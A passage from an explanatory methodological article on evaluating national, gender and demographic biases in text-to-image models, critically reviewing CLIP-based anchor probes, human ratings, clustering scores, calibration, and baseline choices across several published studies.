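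The order within the top group means much less. With 50 images per country, the difference of 0.01 between the USA and the UK could easily be chance. Both scores are also about as high as they could be. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) used the same prompts and model version and compared each "person" image with the other 49. The averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, so images of Americans, Britons and Australians resembled the "person" images about as closely as those images resembled one another.

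Ghosh and Caliskan's human similarity ratings don't settle the order either, because all eight countries from the USA to Italy have scores in the range where the ratings were mostly "very similar".

Skin color can't fully explain the split. Most Argentines have European ancestry, yet "person from Argentina" scored 0.44, the same as "person from Pakistan". The anchor reflects how the model depicts Argentines, and that depiction may not look much like the population.

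Papua New Guinea's score is the hardest to interpret. Its "person" images were no further from the default than from the model's own images of men and women from Papua New Guinea, so the low score may reflect how unusual those "person" images were more than how far they were from the default.

### What the continents look like

The same caution applies to Ghosh and Caliskan's best-known regional result. Images of "a person from Oceania" had a similarity of 0.77 to images of Australians, 0.74 to those of New Zealanders and 0.31 to those of people from Papua New Guinea. The two high scores are good evidence that the model draws people from Oceania as Australians or New Zealanders. The low score adds little evidence, because images of people from Papua New Guinea had a similarity of about 0.31 to almost everything they were compared with.

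Ghosh and Caliskan describe the result as erasing Indigenous peoples, whom they call the majority in Oceania. In fact, more than half of the region's people live in Australia, and few Australians are Indigenous. A representative set of images would therefore also show mostly Australians, with roughly one person in five from Papua New Guinea. An average similarity can't show how far the model falls short of that, so someone would have to look through the 50 pictures and count.

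Other continents have similar gaps. "A person from Asia" looked much more like people from China (0.73) and Japan (0.72) than like people from India (0.49), although India has at least as many people as China. "A person from Africa" resembled Nigerians (0.73) but hardly Egyptians (0.30).

### Kitchens, weddings and libraries

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, looked for a national default in images of everyday situations, such as a wedding, a kitchen or a parking lot, from Stable Diffusion 1 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. For each situation, they generated 250 images without specifying a country and 250 for each of 12 countries, the two most populous on each of six continents. They then averaged the CLIP embeddings of each set and measured the distance between each country's average and the average for the images with no country specified. A smaller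 distance means the country is closer to the default.

The prompts had the form "a library in Brazil". Naik and Nushi had considered adjectives such as "Ethiopian", but these filled the pictures with flags.

Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were usually the furthest from the default in both models. The nearest country depended on the model. In DALL-E 2 it was most often Germany, and in Stable Diffusion it was most often the USA. The 24 kinds of places that Naik and Nushi tested, from gyms to railways, show how consistent this was:

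| Model | Default closer to Germany | Default closer to the USA | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The nearest country also depended on the subject. DALL-E 2's default library was much closer to its Brazilian library (0.01) than to its American one (0.16). Its default village was closest to the Russian version, and its default plaza to the Mexican version. A single national default summarizes many different defaults, so it changes with the list of subjects.

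Even for "person", the results don't fully match Ghosh and Caliskan's. In Stable Diffusion 1, the USA was again the closest country (0.15), but Brazil (0.18) and Mexico (0.19) were slightly closer than Germany (0.21). Ghosh and Caliskan had found Germany much closer than either. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and only Ghosh and Caliskan asked for front-facing photos. Either difference could explain the mismatch.

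A small distance can also mean that the model ignored the country in the prompt. Stable Diffusion's gyms were within 0.03 of the default for all 12 countries. The model may have generated the same gym every time, so the small distance for Nigeria doesn't show that the default gym represents Nigeria well. Comparing the Nigerian images with the German ones would reveal this repetition, since those two sets would also be nearly identical.

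### Asking the people who live there

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, used human ratings instead of an encoder. They showed 540 participants in 27 countries DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion images of ten common things, such as a house, a road and a dress. Half of the images came from prompts that named the participant's country. Participants rated each image from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected those things in their own surroundings.

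When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39. Americans gave the highest ratings (3.35), followed by Indians (3.24) and Canadians (2.82). Greeks (1.94) and Japanese (1.95) gave the lowest. Ratings correlated with a country's population (0.64) but not with its income per person (−0.03).

Adding the country's name raised the average rating by 1.10 points, but the American rating rose by only 0.19. This is some of the best evidence for an American default, because each country's participants serve as their own comparison. If Americans were simply generous raters, both of their ratings would be high, but the difference wouldn't necessarily be small. A small rise can have other causes, though. South Africa's rating rose by only 0.51, partly because participants there weren't impressed by the images that named South Africa either (3.25).

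Basu and colleagues' ratings and Naik and Nushi's distances have six countries and five subjects in common: weddings, kitchens, parks, beaches and festivals. The table compares their results for DALL-E 2. The distances are averaged over those five subjects, while the ratings cover all ten subjects that participants saw.

| Country | Distance from the default | Residents' rating of default images |
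|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.04 | 2.65 |
| USA | 0.05 | 3.24 |
| Germany | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Australia | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| Mexico | 0.09 | 2.74 |
| India | 0.11 | 3.44 |

India is the furthest from the default according to CLIP, but Indian participants gave the default images the highest rating. German participants gave the lowest rating of the six, even though Germany is close to the default according to CLIP.

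German participants rated DALL-E 2's images from prompts that named Germany at 4.03, almost two points above the default images. They saw a clear difference between two sets of images that CLIP placed close together. Their high rating makes it unlikely that the default matched Germany in CLIP only because DALL-E 2's pictures of Germany are unrealistic. Some of the difference in ratings may come from the flags among the ten subjects, since a default flag is unlikely to be German. Some may also come from the word "typical", which Basu and colleagues added whenever they named a country.

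India is different because one picture can suit several countries. An Indian participant may see plain concrete houses and modern apartment blocks every day and give pictures of both a high rating. CLIP compares a picture of an apartment block with the images the model usually generates for India, which may mostly show saris and marigolds.

People's ratings have limits too. Basu and colleagues tried to recruit in 88 countries but got enough responses in only 27. They had two participants from Nigeria and none from Ethiopia, so their study can't be used to check the embedding results for the countries that seem furthest from the default. Participants in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently, and people who do paid online surveys probably live in wealthier and more urban surroundings than most people in their countries.

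Basu and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could replace the participants. They used it to score how well images matched a description such as "high definition image of a typical house in India". CLIP reliably gave higher scores to images whose prompts had named the country. But when they compared images in pairs, CLIP's ranking matched the participants' only 52.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

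Comparing images with images worked no better. The researchers predicted the rating of each Stable Diffusion image from the most similar DALL-E 2 image that people in the same country had already rated. With CLIP's image embeddings, the mean squared error was 1.38 for default images and 1.56 for images that named a country. Guessing a rating of 3 every time would have given errors of 1.18 and 0.83. The test was hard because each prediction had only four rated images to choose from, but the results do not support the idea that residents would give similar ratings to images with similar embeddings.

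*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI, most of which measured culture through stand-ins such as nationality, food or clothing. It cites earlier findings that automated scores often conflict with people's judgments, but also that those judgments are hard to reproduce. Participants in its workshops concluded that members of a culture should be the ones to evaluate pictures of it.

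### Comparing countries through clusters

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied country anchors to five newer open-weight models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. They chose six countries (China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the USA) and 36 subjects, including houses, desserts, farmers and wild animals. They used each subject in three versions: "traditional", "modern" and with no era specified. They also generated images without naming a country.

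Instead of averaging similarities, they compared how each country's images were distributed among groups of similar pictures. They did this separately for each model:

1. CLIP turns every image into an embedding.
2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions along which the embeddings vary most and keeps only each image's position along those two.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the images into clusters of nearby points.
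4. The researchers calculate what share of each country's images falls into each cluster.

Each country now has a list of shares that add up to 1. To compare two lists, p and q, the researchers calculate their cosine similarity and their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical lists and grows as they differ:

JSD(p, q) = ½ × Σ pₖ log(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ × Σ qₖ log(qₖ / mₖ), with mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2

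The proximity score is the harmonic mean of the cosine and 1 − JSD:

proximity = 2 × cos(p, q) × (1 − JSD) / (cos(p, q) + 1 − JSD)

A harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. Averaged over the five models, the three closest pairs were

| Pair | Proximity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| USA and no country | 0.892 | 0.844–0.931 |
| China and South Korea | 0.888 | 0.835–0.932 |
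| Kenya and Nigeria | 0.864 | 0.811–0.911 |

Seo and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence of a robust default that resembles the USA. The five models gave very similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusual model. The paper also includes default pictures of a wedding couple, a chef and a farmer that look nearly the same as the American ones.

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the default isn't clearly closer to the USA than China is to South Korea. That comparison matters less than whether the USA is closer to the default than the other five countries are. Seo and colleagues report that India often groups with both the USA and the default, so even in this small set, the USA isn't always the only country close to the default.

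### What the clusters leave out

Proximity scores near 0.9 indicate less similarity than they seem to. Suppose one country's images are split among three clusters 50%, 30% and 20%, and another's are split 20%, 30% and 50%. The cosine is 0.76, the divergence is 0.07 with natural logarithms, and the proximity is still 0.84, even though the most common kind of picture for one country is the least common for the other.

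The choice of subjects also raises the scores. Every country has pictures of the same 36 subjects, and a dessert differs from a farmer much more than an American farmer differs from a Kenyan one. The two directions along which the pictures vary most are therefore likely to separate food from people or close-ups from landscapes. If the clusters mostly correspond to subjects, every country will have a similar share of its pictures in each cluster, even if the countries' pictures of the same subject look different.

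Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions makes this worse. If the first direction separated people from objects, the second indoor from outdoor scenes, and the third American from German kitchens, the analysis would discard the third, and the two sets of kitchens would land in the same place. Seo and colleagues specify two components in the version of the study published in 2026. Repeating the analysis with 10 or 50 components would show whether the USA and the default stay as close.

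The number of clusters matters in the same way. With a single cluster, every pair of countries would have a proximity of 1. With very many clusters, even two batches of images for the same country could look different.

The shares also don't show which images fell into which cluster. If the default weddings fell into the first cluster and the default chefs into the second, while the American ones did the reverse, the two lists of shares would be identical. Comparing each default image with images of the same subject, as Naik and Nushi did, avoids this problem.

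An evaluator could check for all these effects by shuffling the labels "USA" and "no country" within each subject and recalculating the score many times. The shuffled sets differ only by chance, so their scores show the highest value to realistically expect. If that value is about 0.90, a score of 0.892 means the default and the USA are practically indistinguishable by this method, but if it is 0.99, they are clearly different.

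### Traditional and modern as anchors

Seo and colleagues' other probe used eras as anchors. For each category, such as food or architecture, they averaged the embeddings of the traditional images and those of the modern ones. They then scored each image x by subtracting:

margin = cos(x, traditional average) − cos(x, modern average)

The margin is positive when an image leans traditional and negative when it leans modern. Average margins for each country and model ranged from −0.10 (the USA in HiDream) to 0.04 (Kenya in FLUX.1), while the cosines were mostly around 0.8.

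Testing six countries and the default in five models gives 35 margins, of which one or two would look significant at the 0.05 level by chance alone. Seo and colleagues corrected for this within each model by limiting the expected share of false positives among their findings. Eleven margins remained significant. In ten of them, the USA and the default leaned modern in all five models, and in the other, Kenya leaned traditional in FLUX.1.

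The remaining 24 margins don't show a lean in either direction. The detailed results still label every country "traditional" or "modern" based only on the sign of its margin, but the labels aren't meaningful for these 24. China, for example, is labeled traditional in HiDream with a margin of 0.00 and a p-value of 0.99.

Averaging the published cosines over the five models reveals something that the margins hide:

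| Images | Cosine with the traditional average | Cosine with the modern average | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.75 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| No country | 0.78 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Nigeria | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| China | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| India | 0.84 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Kenya | 0.80 | 0.79 | +0.02 |

The American images are less similar to the modern average than the Nigerian images are. The American images lean modern only because they are even less similar to the traditional average.

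The likely reason is that the averages cover a whole category rather than a single country. Five of the six named countries are in Asia or Africa, so the average traditional house is mostly an Asian or African one. A traditional American farmhouse would be far from that average without being modern. The lean toward "modern" in the USA and default images may therefore partly reflect that they don't look Asian or African. Comparing each country's images with averages of its own traditional and modern versions would separate the two meanings. For the USA, it would show whether a typical American house leans modern by American standards.

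The lean also varied with the subject. Clothing and sports leaned modern for most countries, while houses, landmarks and religious rituals leaned traditional. For the USA and the default, those three subjects often leaned modern too. This supports the idea that the default is closer to the USA than to the other five countries, but both probes use the same images and the same encoder, so they aren't independent evidence.

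### When the score stays flat and the ratings fall

Seo and colleagues had people rate the output of image-editing models that changed a picture five times in a row to represent, for instance, a traditional wedding in Kenya. Seventeen people with firsthand knowledge of the six countries, each rating only their own country's pictures, scored them for image quality and cultural representation. The study didn't ask people whether the default images look American.

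The researchers also used CLIPScore to measure how well each picture matched its prompt. Over five rounds of editing, CLIPScore rose by 0.7% on average, while the human ratings fell by 44%. (The figures for each model and country average to a fall of about 41%.) The ratings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell by only about 3%, so almost all of the decline came from the other four models.

Seo and colleagues describe the decline as cultural erosion that CLIPScore fails to detect. However, the ratings combine culture with image quality, and repeated editing damages pictures in ways unrelated to culture. An automatic measure of visual appeal had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore. Much of the decline could therefore be ordinary loss of quality.

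CLIP's scores barely changed even though people saw the pictures get much worse. CLIPScore compares images with text, while the proximity scores are based on comparisons between images, so this result doesn't directly test them. But it is a good reason to have people check the proximity scores too, for example by asking them to guess which country a default picture shows.

### Is the default American?

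Of the six countries, only the USA is in the Americas, Europe or Oceania. The probe forces a choice among these six, so a default that looked Canadian, German or Australian would probably also have come out closest to the USA. Seo and colleagues' wording reflects this uncertainty. They describe the models' default depictions as "Global-North" in the abstract of the 2025 version and as "U.S.-like" in the abstract of the published version. The results fit both descriptions, except that South Korea, the other rich country in the set, paired with China.

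The older studies suggest that Germany would have scored nearly as high, and perhaps Canada too. Germany was most often the closest country in DALL-E 2, and Germany and Canada were both in Ghosh and Caliskan's top group, though Canada's similarity was 0.09 lower than the USA's. The best reason to prefer "American" is that, among Basu and colleagues' participants, Canadians rated the default images 0.53 points lower than Americans did, and Germans 1.09 points lower. For houses from DALL-E 2, though, Americans and Canadians together gave an average rating of 3.95, compared with 2.09 in the other countries, so "North American" may describe those images better.

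The "USA" anchor also represents only part of the country. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) compared images for a generic "USA" prompt with images for individual states and their capitals. It used FLUX.1 schnell, which Seo and colleagues also tested, and a larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The generic images showed a narrow, urban version of the country. In FLUX.1, they were closest to images of states such as New Jersey, Michigan and Illinois, and Hawaii and Alaska were among the furthest. Default images that resemble the "USA" images may therefore resemble New Jersey but not Alaska.

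*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found the same narrowness by comparing generated images with real photographs. The researchers made 250 images for each combination of a thing and a country and measured precision and recall. Precision is high when the generated images look like plausible photographs from the country, and recall is high when they cover the full range of real ones. Precision was moderate to high, but recall was close to zero. For instance, the generated cars in India were mostly old and dilapidated, while real photographs showed far more variety. A default car could therefore be far from the model's Indian cars and still look like many real cars in India. The problem was milder for the USA.

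Some of the resemblance may come from the ground. In *GeoDiv* (2026), which measured variety in generated images of everyday things, most of the image sets showed only grass for the USA, only dirt or gravel for Nigeria, and no grass for India or Egypt. Cars in Nigeria and Egypt mostly stood on unpaved surfaces, even in images from FLUX.1, which otherwise drew paved ones. If a model puts a lawn in front of its default house, the lawn could make the picture closer to the American anchor than to the Nigerian one, whatever the house looks like. Covering the ground in every picture and repeating the probe would show how much the ground contributes.

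The best evidence about countries in the newer commercial systems comes from Urman and colleagues, who found that the rewritten prompts for the USA were closer than any others to those that named no country. They covered many more places than Seo and colleagues, who used six countries. But only the prompts for the USA, the UK, Australia and India were in English, like the prompts without a country, so the audit can't show whether an English prompt about Germany would have been just as close.

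*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* examined images from two commercial systems, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. When the prompt described a person without details, software classified more than 96% of the people as white, and most appeared to be between 20 and 35. The pattern was stable across different wordings. It agrees with the light-skinned default that Ghosh and Caliskan found three years earlier. But it doesn't point to the USA in particular, because a default that matched the American population would be less than 60% white and not Hispanic.

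## From a similarity difference to a claim of bias

Ghosh and Caliskan found that images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to images of "a man" and 0.59 to images of "a woman". It doesn't follow that 64% of the people were men, or even that most of them were. Suppose every "person" image could have come from either the "man" set or the "woman" set. The two averages then depend on the share of men, but also on how much the men resemble one another, how much the women do, and how much the men resemble the women. All three rows of this table lead to 0.64 and 0.59:

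| Similarity among men | Similarity among women | Similarity between men and women | Share of men in the "person" images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 90% |

In the first row, for example, the similarity to "man" is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.64. The values in the first three columns are hypothetical because the study doesn't report the real ones, which readers would need to convert its scores into a share of men.

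### Calibrating the score with held-out images

An evaluator can fill this gap by scoring some images whose anchor is known. The following method is a suggestion, not an established procedure from the published studies.

1. Generate twice as many images for each anchor as the reference set needs, and hold half of them out.
2. Calculate the association score of each held-out image in exactly the same way as for the test images.
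3. Average the scores of the held-out "man" images, the held-out "woman" images and the test images.
4. Find where the test average lies between the other two.

If a share p of the test images resembles the "man" images and the rest resemble the "woman" images, then

test average = p × (man average) + (1 − p) × (woman average)

and solving for p gives

p = (test average − woman average) / (man average − woman average)

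Suppose the held-out "man" images average +0.10, the "woman" images −0.08 and the test concept +0.046. Then p = (0.046 + 0.08) / (0.10 + 0.08) = 0.70, so the estimated mix is 70% man-like. "Man-like" is accurate because the score measures resemblance to the model's pictures of men.

The images have to be held out because an image left in its own reference set matches itself perfectly, which exaggerates the distance between the anchors.

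In this example, a score of zero corresponds to a mix that is 44% man-like, while an even mix would score +0.01. Calibration also removes the effect of the encoder's scale, so if another encoder made all three averages four times as large, the estimate would still be 70%. Unequal variety between the anchors doesn't distort the estimate either, because it affects the held-out scores and the test score in the same way.

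### What breaks the calibration

The formula assumes that the test images are a mixture of anchor-like images, and this is easy to check. In a true mixture, the average similarity among the test images is

p × (similarity to "man") + (1 − p) × (similarity to "woman")

so it must lie between the two similarities to the anchors. For Ghosh and Caliskan's "person" images, that means between 0.59 and 0.64. But in Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan's later study with the same prompt, these averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. If both studies calculated similarity in the same way, the "person" images had something in common that the "man" and "woman" images lacked. Even the table above is then too simple for the real data.

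One common reason for such a failure is that images of the test concept contain things the anchor images lack. Suppose the encoder associates white coats with men, and the coats raise the score of every doctor image by 0.02. Without the coats, the test average would be 0.026 instead of 0.046, and the estimated mix would be 59% man-like instead of 70%. Using "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" as anchors mostly solves this, because the coats then appear in all the sets.

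However, the model may ignore the gender in such prompts. If 31% of the supposed women doctors are men, a result of 70% corresponds to about 79% men (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.31).

Images that resemble neither anchor, such as empty operating rooms, also distort the estimate. You can usually see this in the individual scores, because the scores for a real mixture of men and women should form two clumps, near +0.10 and −0.08. An estimate below 0% or above 100% is clearly wrong. For example, a test average of +0.13 would give 117%, perhaps because the images contain more beards and hard hats than the ordinary pictures of men.

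For gender, counting the people is usually easier than calibrating. Calibration is more useful for anchors such as Germany and Nigeria, where there is no single thing to count.

### Images from one prompt are not enough

With only fifty images, the estimated mix of 70% is very uncertain. If the scores within each held-out set have a standard deviation of 0.04, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 85%. This interval covers only the chance variation between images from the same prompts. Another wording of the test concept might have given a different result.

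In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of people of different ages "jogging" or "running". About 60% of the images for "jogging" contained a woman, while about 80% of those for "running" contained a man. An evaluator who tested for gender bias in images of exercise with only one of these words could get a precise result that the other word would reverse.

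If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.09 and the averages for different wordings have one of 0.03, the standard error of the concept's score is

√(0.03² / number of wordings + 0.09² / number of images)

| Wordings | Images per wording | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.013 |

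Spreading 50 images over ten wordings of a prompt halves the error, while generating 950 more images from the same prompt barely reduces it. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for its social bias benchmark of 47,040 prompts. Scores from one image per prompt differed by only 0.97% from scores from eight.

A *bootstrap* that resamples both prompts and images gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty from each. The evaluator draws ten wordings at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, then draws images for each wording in the same way and recalculates the score. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The anchor wordings and images need resampling too. T2IAT's permutation test already shuffles whole prompts instead of single images. With only two or three wordings, the bootstrap interval will be too narrow,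 because so few wordings can't show how much others would differ.

### Many anchors and small differences

If a test concept were equally close to all of Ghosh and Caliskan's 27 countries, testing all 351 pairs at the 0.05 level would produce about 18 significant differences. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00014. This makes any false positive unlikely but misses many real differences.

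The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, and so does every p-value before it.

The choice of correction changes the result of one of Wang and colleagues' eight T2IAT tests. Four tests had p-values below 0.05, the highest being 0.019 for the link between dark skin and pleasantness. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so only the other three remain significant. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the fourth-smallest p-value with 0.05 × 4/8 = 0.025, so the skin result remains significant too. A result that depends on the choice of correction needs to be tested again with new images.

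An evaluator also needs new images when the idea for a test comes from the pictures themselves, as ViBEx encourages. Someone who notices five scarves among the women and none among the men, and then tests "scarf" on the same 100 images, will probably find a difference even if it arose by chance. Eschner and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new images to check the experts' findings.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, since they make trivial differences statistically significant. Girrbach and colleagues analyzed 2,293,295 images in their study of everyday scenes. If those images were independent, a share of 50.1% men would be three standard errors from one half, a difference nobody would notice. An evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example ten percentage points, and report the estimate with its interval. An interval from 51%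 to 53% men is strong evidence of a tiny imbalance, while one from 45% to 85% is too wide to show whether there is a large one.

### Counting attributes instead

Several recent benchmarks classify what the images show and count the labels, which gives percentages directly. Girrbach and colleagues used software to find each person, crop the picture to that person and label their apparent gender. In a check on 229 photographs with one person each, 228 labels matched those of human annotators. Cropping has an advantage over comparing whole images because it prevents the background, such as a kitchen, from affecting the gender label.

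The method excluded about 29% of the 3.2 million images because they showed nobody, nobody with a clear gender, or both men and women. If a model usually draws couples for "a person at a wedding", the result for weddings depends on the few pictures without couples, or the prompt drops out of the analysis. When the researchers added "nonbinary" as an option, the software applied that label to 332 of almost 5.7 million detected people, too few to analyze.

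Luo and colleagues trained a vision-language model to label sex, race and age. On 1,000 generated images, it agreed with human annotators 97.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.5% for CLIP. CLIP's agreement was 87.2% for sex but 37.9% for age. CLIP was used here to classify images with written labels, so the result doesn't directly measure how accurately it compares images. It is still a reason to be careful with anchors such as "young" and "old".

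An evaluator can quickly find anchors that differ in more than one way by counting the people in the images. When Luo and colleagues asked a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL for "a tennis player", 51% of the players were women. The share was 56% for a white player, 40% for a Black player, 35% for an East Asian player and 22% for a South Asian player. If an evaluator used these images as anchors for race, the concept "man" might lean toward "South Asian" only because that set contains more men.

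Good labels can still lead to a misleading score. Luo and colleagues compare the demographic mix in the images with a real-world mix by calculating (cosine + 1)/2, the rescaling ViBEx also uses. If the target is half women and a model draws only men, the cosine is 0.71 and the score is 85%. The eight models' overall scores, which average over sex, race and age, lie between 82% and 89%, so these high percentages don't show that the models have little bias.

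Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmergencyBias*, counted people by role as well as by gender. They had seven models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-3.1-flash-image-preview, draw six kinds of emergencies, such as an apartment fire or a fall on a subway platform. When the prompt specified no gender, 86% of the people in danger were men, as were 69% of the nearest bystanders. On average, the gender shares were 27 percentage points from an even split, compared with 15 points in similar scenes without an emergency. The imbalance was smallest for the Gemini model (9 points) and much larger for GPT-Image-1.5 (28 points).

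The researchers also specified the bystander's gender and recorded whether that person helped. Men helped in 61.5% of the images and women in 55.6%. On the researchers' scale this is a gap of 2.5, but the seven models' individual gaps average 7.6. The scale ignores direction, so the pooled gap is probably smaller because women helped more often in some models. The claim that image models show men as helpers would therefore be too broad. The 4,200 emergency images also come from only six scenarios, which limits what they can show about emergencies in general.

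An ordinary anchor probe could hardly have produced these findings. If a picture shows a man in the water and a woman throwing a rope, its embedding combines both people, so comparing it with pictures of men and women doesn't show who is rescuing whom.

| Feature of the images | Anchor probe | Classifying and counting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men and women | Only indirectly, after calibration | Yes, if the people are clearly visible |
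| Who does what | Usually not | Yes, if someone labels the roles |
| Differences in color, style or setting that nobody listed | Often, but without identifying them | Only with a broad enough list of labels |
| Pictures without people | Yes | Only by counting objects or other features |
| Nonbinary people | Can detect a distinctive look, but not a share | Cannot determine gender from appearance |

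Counts also depend on the software. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues repeated two earlier audits of how Stable Diffusion draws professions, using a different detector. They got 28% women where the first audit had reported 31%, and 20% where the second had reported 32%. Their own method lists whatever objects a detector finds, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose categories first. This is a useful compromise, but it still can't count anything the detector has no label for.

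### Does the association survive a change of scene?

A lean toward "man" for "doctor" may come from the people in the images or from the hospital around them. One way to find out is to change the setting. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) did this for 92 occupations ("roles" in the paper), comparing a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", with prompts that put the person in a related scene, such as examining a patient, or an unrelated one, such as exercising in a park. Four models generated 66,240 images, and GPT-5-mini labeled up to 30 kinds of attributes in each.

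Many gender associations barely changed between scenes. Across all the scenes, dancers were women in 98% to 100% of the images, depending on the model, and carpenters were men in 97% to 100%. The association was less stable for housekeepers in FLUX.1's images, who were women 86% of the time, with significant differences between the three kinds of scenes. The most persistent examples were selected from 96,310 labels, so they don't show how common such persistence is.

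The study's headline result is easy to misread. Kolli and colleagues measure how concentrated an attribute is, where H is the entropy of its labels and K is the number of possible labels:

concentration = 1 − H / log K

Concentration is 1 if one label always appears and 0 if all labels appear equally often. With all the roles combined, it rose by 0.047 in unrelated scenes. The researchers resampled whole roles 1,000 times, which is appropriate for a claim about roles in general, and got an interval from 0.030 to 0.050. But when they calculated concentration for each role separately and averaged the results, it fell by 0.031.

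Both results can be true. Suppose a model always draws bakers in warm colors and surgeons in cool ones. Each role has a concentration of 1, but the two combined have a concentration of 0 because their colors are evenly split. Now suppose the model draws 80% of each role in warm colors when the scene is a park. The combined concentration rises to 0.28, while the concentration for each role falls to 0.28. The roles have become more alike, and the association between each role and its colors is weaker. The rise of 0.047 therefore isn't evidence that unrelated scenes strengthen stereotypes.

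The test of whether rewording the prompt matters is also weaker than it looks. Kolli and colleagues found no significant effect for 93.3% of the combinations of role and label. But the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images from plain prompts, and a test can hardly detect a change in a label that rare. For camera attributes, whose labels appeared in 23.5% of the images on average, only 64.9% of the combinations showed no significant effect. The clearest evidence of persistence after rewording is therefore the raw percentages for common labels such as gender.

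An anchor probe can use the same design by varying the setting. If "doctor" is closer to "man" than to "woman" in a hospital but not in a park, the hospital setting probably contributes to the difference. If the difference is the same in both places, the setting is unlikely to explain it.

### Biased compared with what?

Even with a reliable percentage, whether the evaluator finds bias can depend on the baseline. About 40% of dentists in the United States are women. A model that draws women in 45% of its pictures of dentists shows too few women compared with an equal split, but too many compared with the US workforce. Compared with the workforce of a country where most dentists are women, it shows too few.

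Tang and colleagues use equal shares as their baseline, which needs no outside data and doesn't carry past discrimination into the target. But the target depends on the choice of categories, just as an anchor probe depends on its list of anchors. They sort people into young, middle-aged and older, so the target for older people is one third. If the only categories were "young" and "old", it would be one half.

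Equal shares can also conflict with the facts. Wan and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, where attempts at diversity led to inaccurate and offensive pictures. In 2024 it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several races.

Luo and colleagues use real-world shares, taking general demographics from the world population and occupational ones from US labor statistics. They call these sources "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets". This caution is justified because a model with users in many countries has no single workforce to match. A model that matches present shares also reproduces present inequalities, though one that exaggerates those inequalities is harder to defend.

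The meaning of a result depends on the baseline. Girrbach and colleagues compared generated images with US labor statistics for 365 occupations. In images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of men was higher than in the real workforce for 82% of the jobs held mostly by men, which the researchers count as amplified bias. The share of women was lower than in the real workforce for 59% of the jobs held mostly by women, which they count as reduced bias. This second result is often an improvement if the baseline is equal shares, but compared with the real workforce, the model shows too few women in both groups of jobs.

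A third option is to ask what users want or expect. Wan and colleagues recommend considering the preferences of different communities, which they say very few studies of bias reduction have done. They also warn that a diverse set of pictures doesn't necessarily make people feel included. This baseline fits a model's purpose better than a universal formula, but users disagree, and some expect stereotypes. Even if most users expect every nurse to be a woman, it doesn't follow that the model should draw only women.

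None of these baselines is correct for every purpose. A company illustrating a report on today's workforce has reason to use real shares, while a publisher of children's books about careers may prefer equal ones. An evaluator can compare the same percentage with both baselines, which takes almost no extra work and shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

### Who decides whether an entanglement is a harm?

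Kolli and colleagues found gloves in about 30% of the images of welders and women in 99% of the images of nurses. Both figures barely changed across kinds of scene. But gloves protect welders, while showing nurses almost always as women leaves out the many men who are nurses. The researchers acknowledge that their scores can't be used to make this distinction, and that calling an association a stereotype requires a normative judgment.

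Luo and colleagues try to build part of that judgment into the measurement. They use pairs of favorable and unfavorable descriptions, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person". They call it *ignorance* when a model draws too many white people for both, as a default regardless of the description, and *discrimination* when it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". All eight models leaned toward discrimination, with scores from 62.5 to 65.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral.

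The distinction is useful for anchor probes because a single association score mixes the model's default with the effect of the concept. Subtracting the score for "poor" from the score for "rich" mostly removes the default, but someone still has to decide which descriptions are favorable. The labels can also make a harmful default sound innocent. For example, a model that never draws dark-skinned people excludes them, but the labels classify this only as "ignorance".

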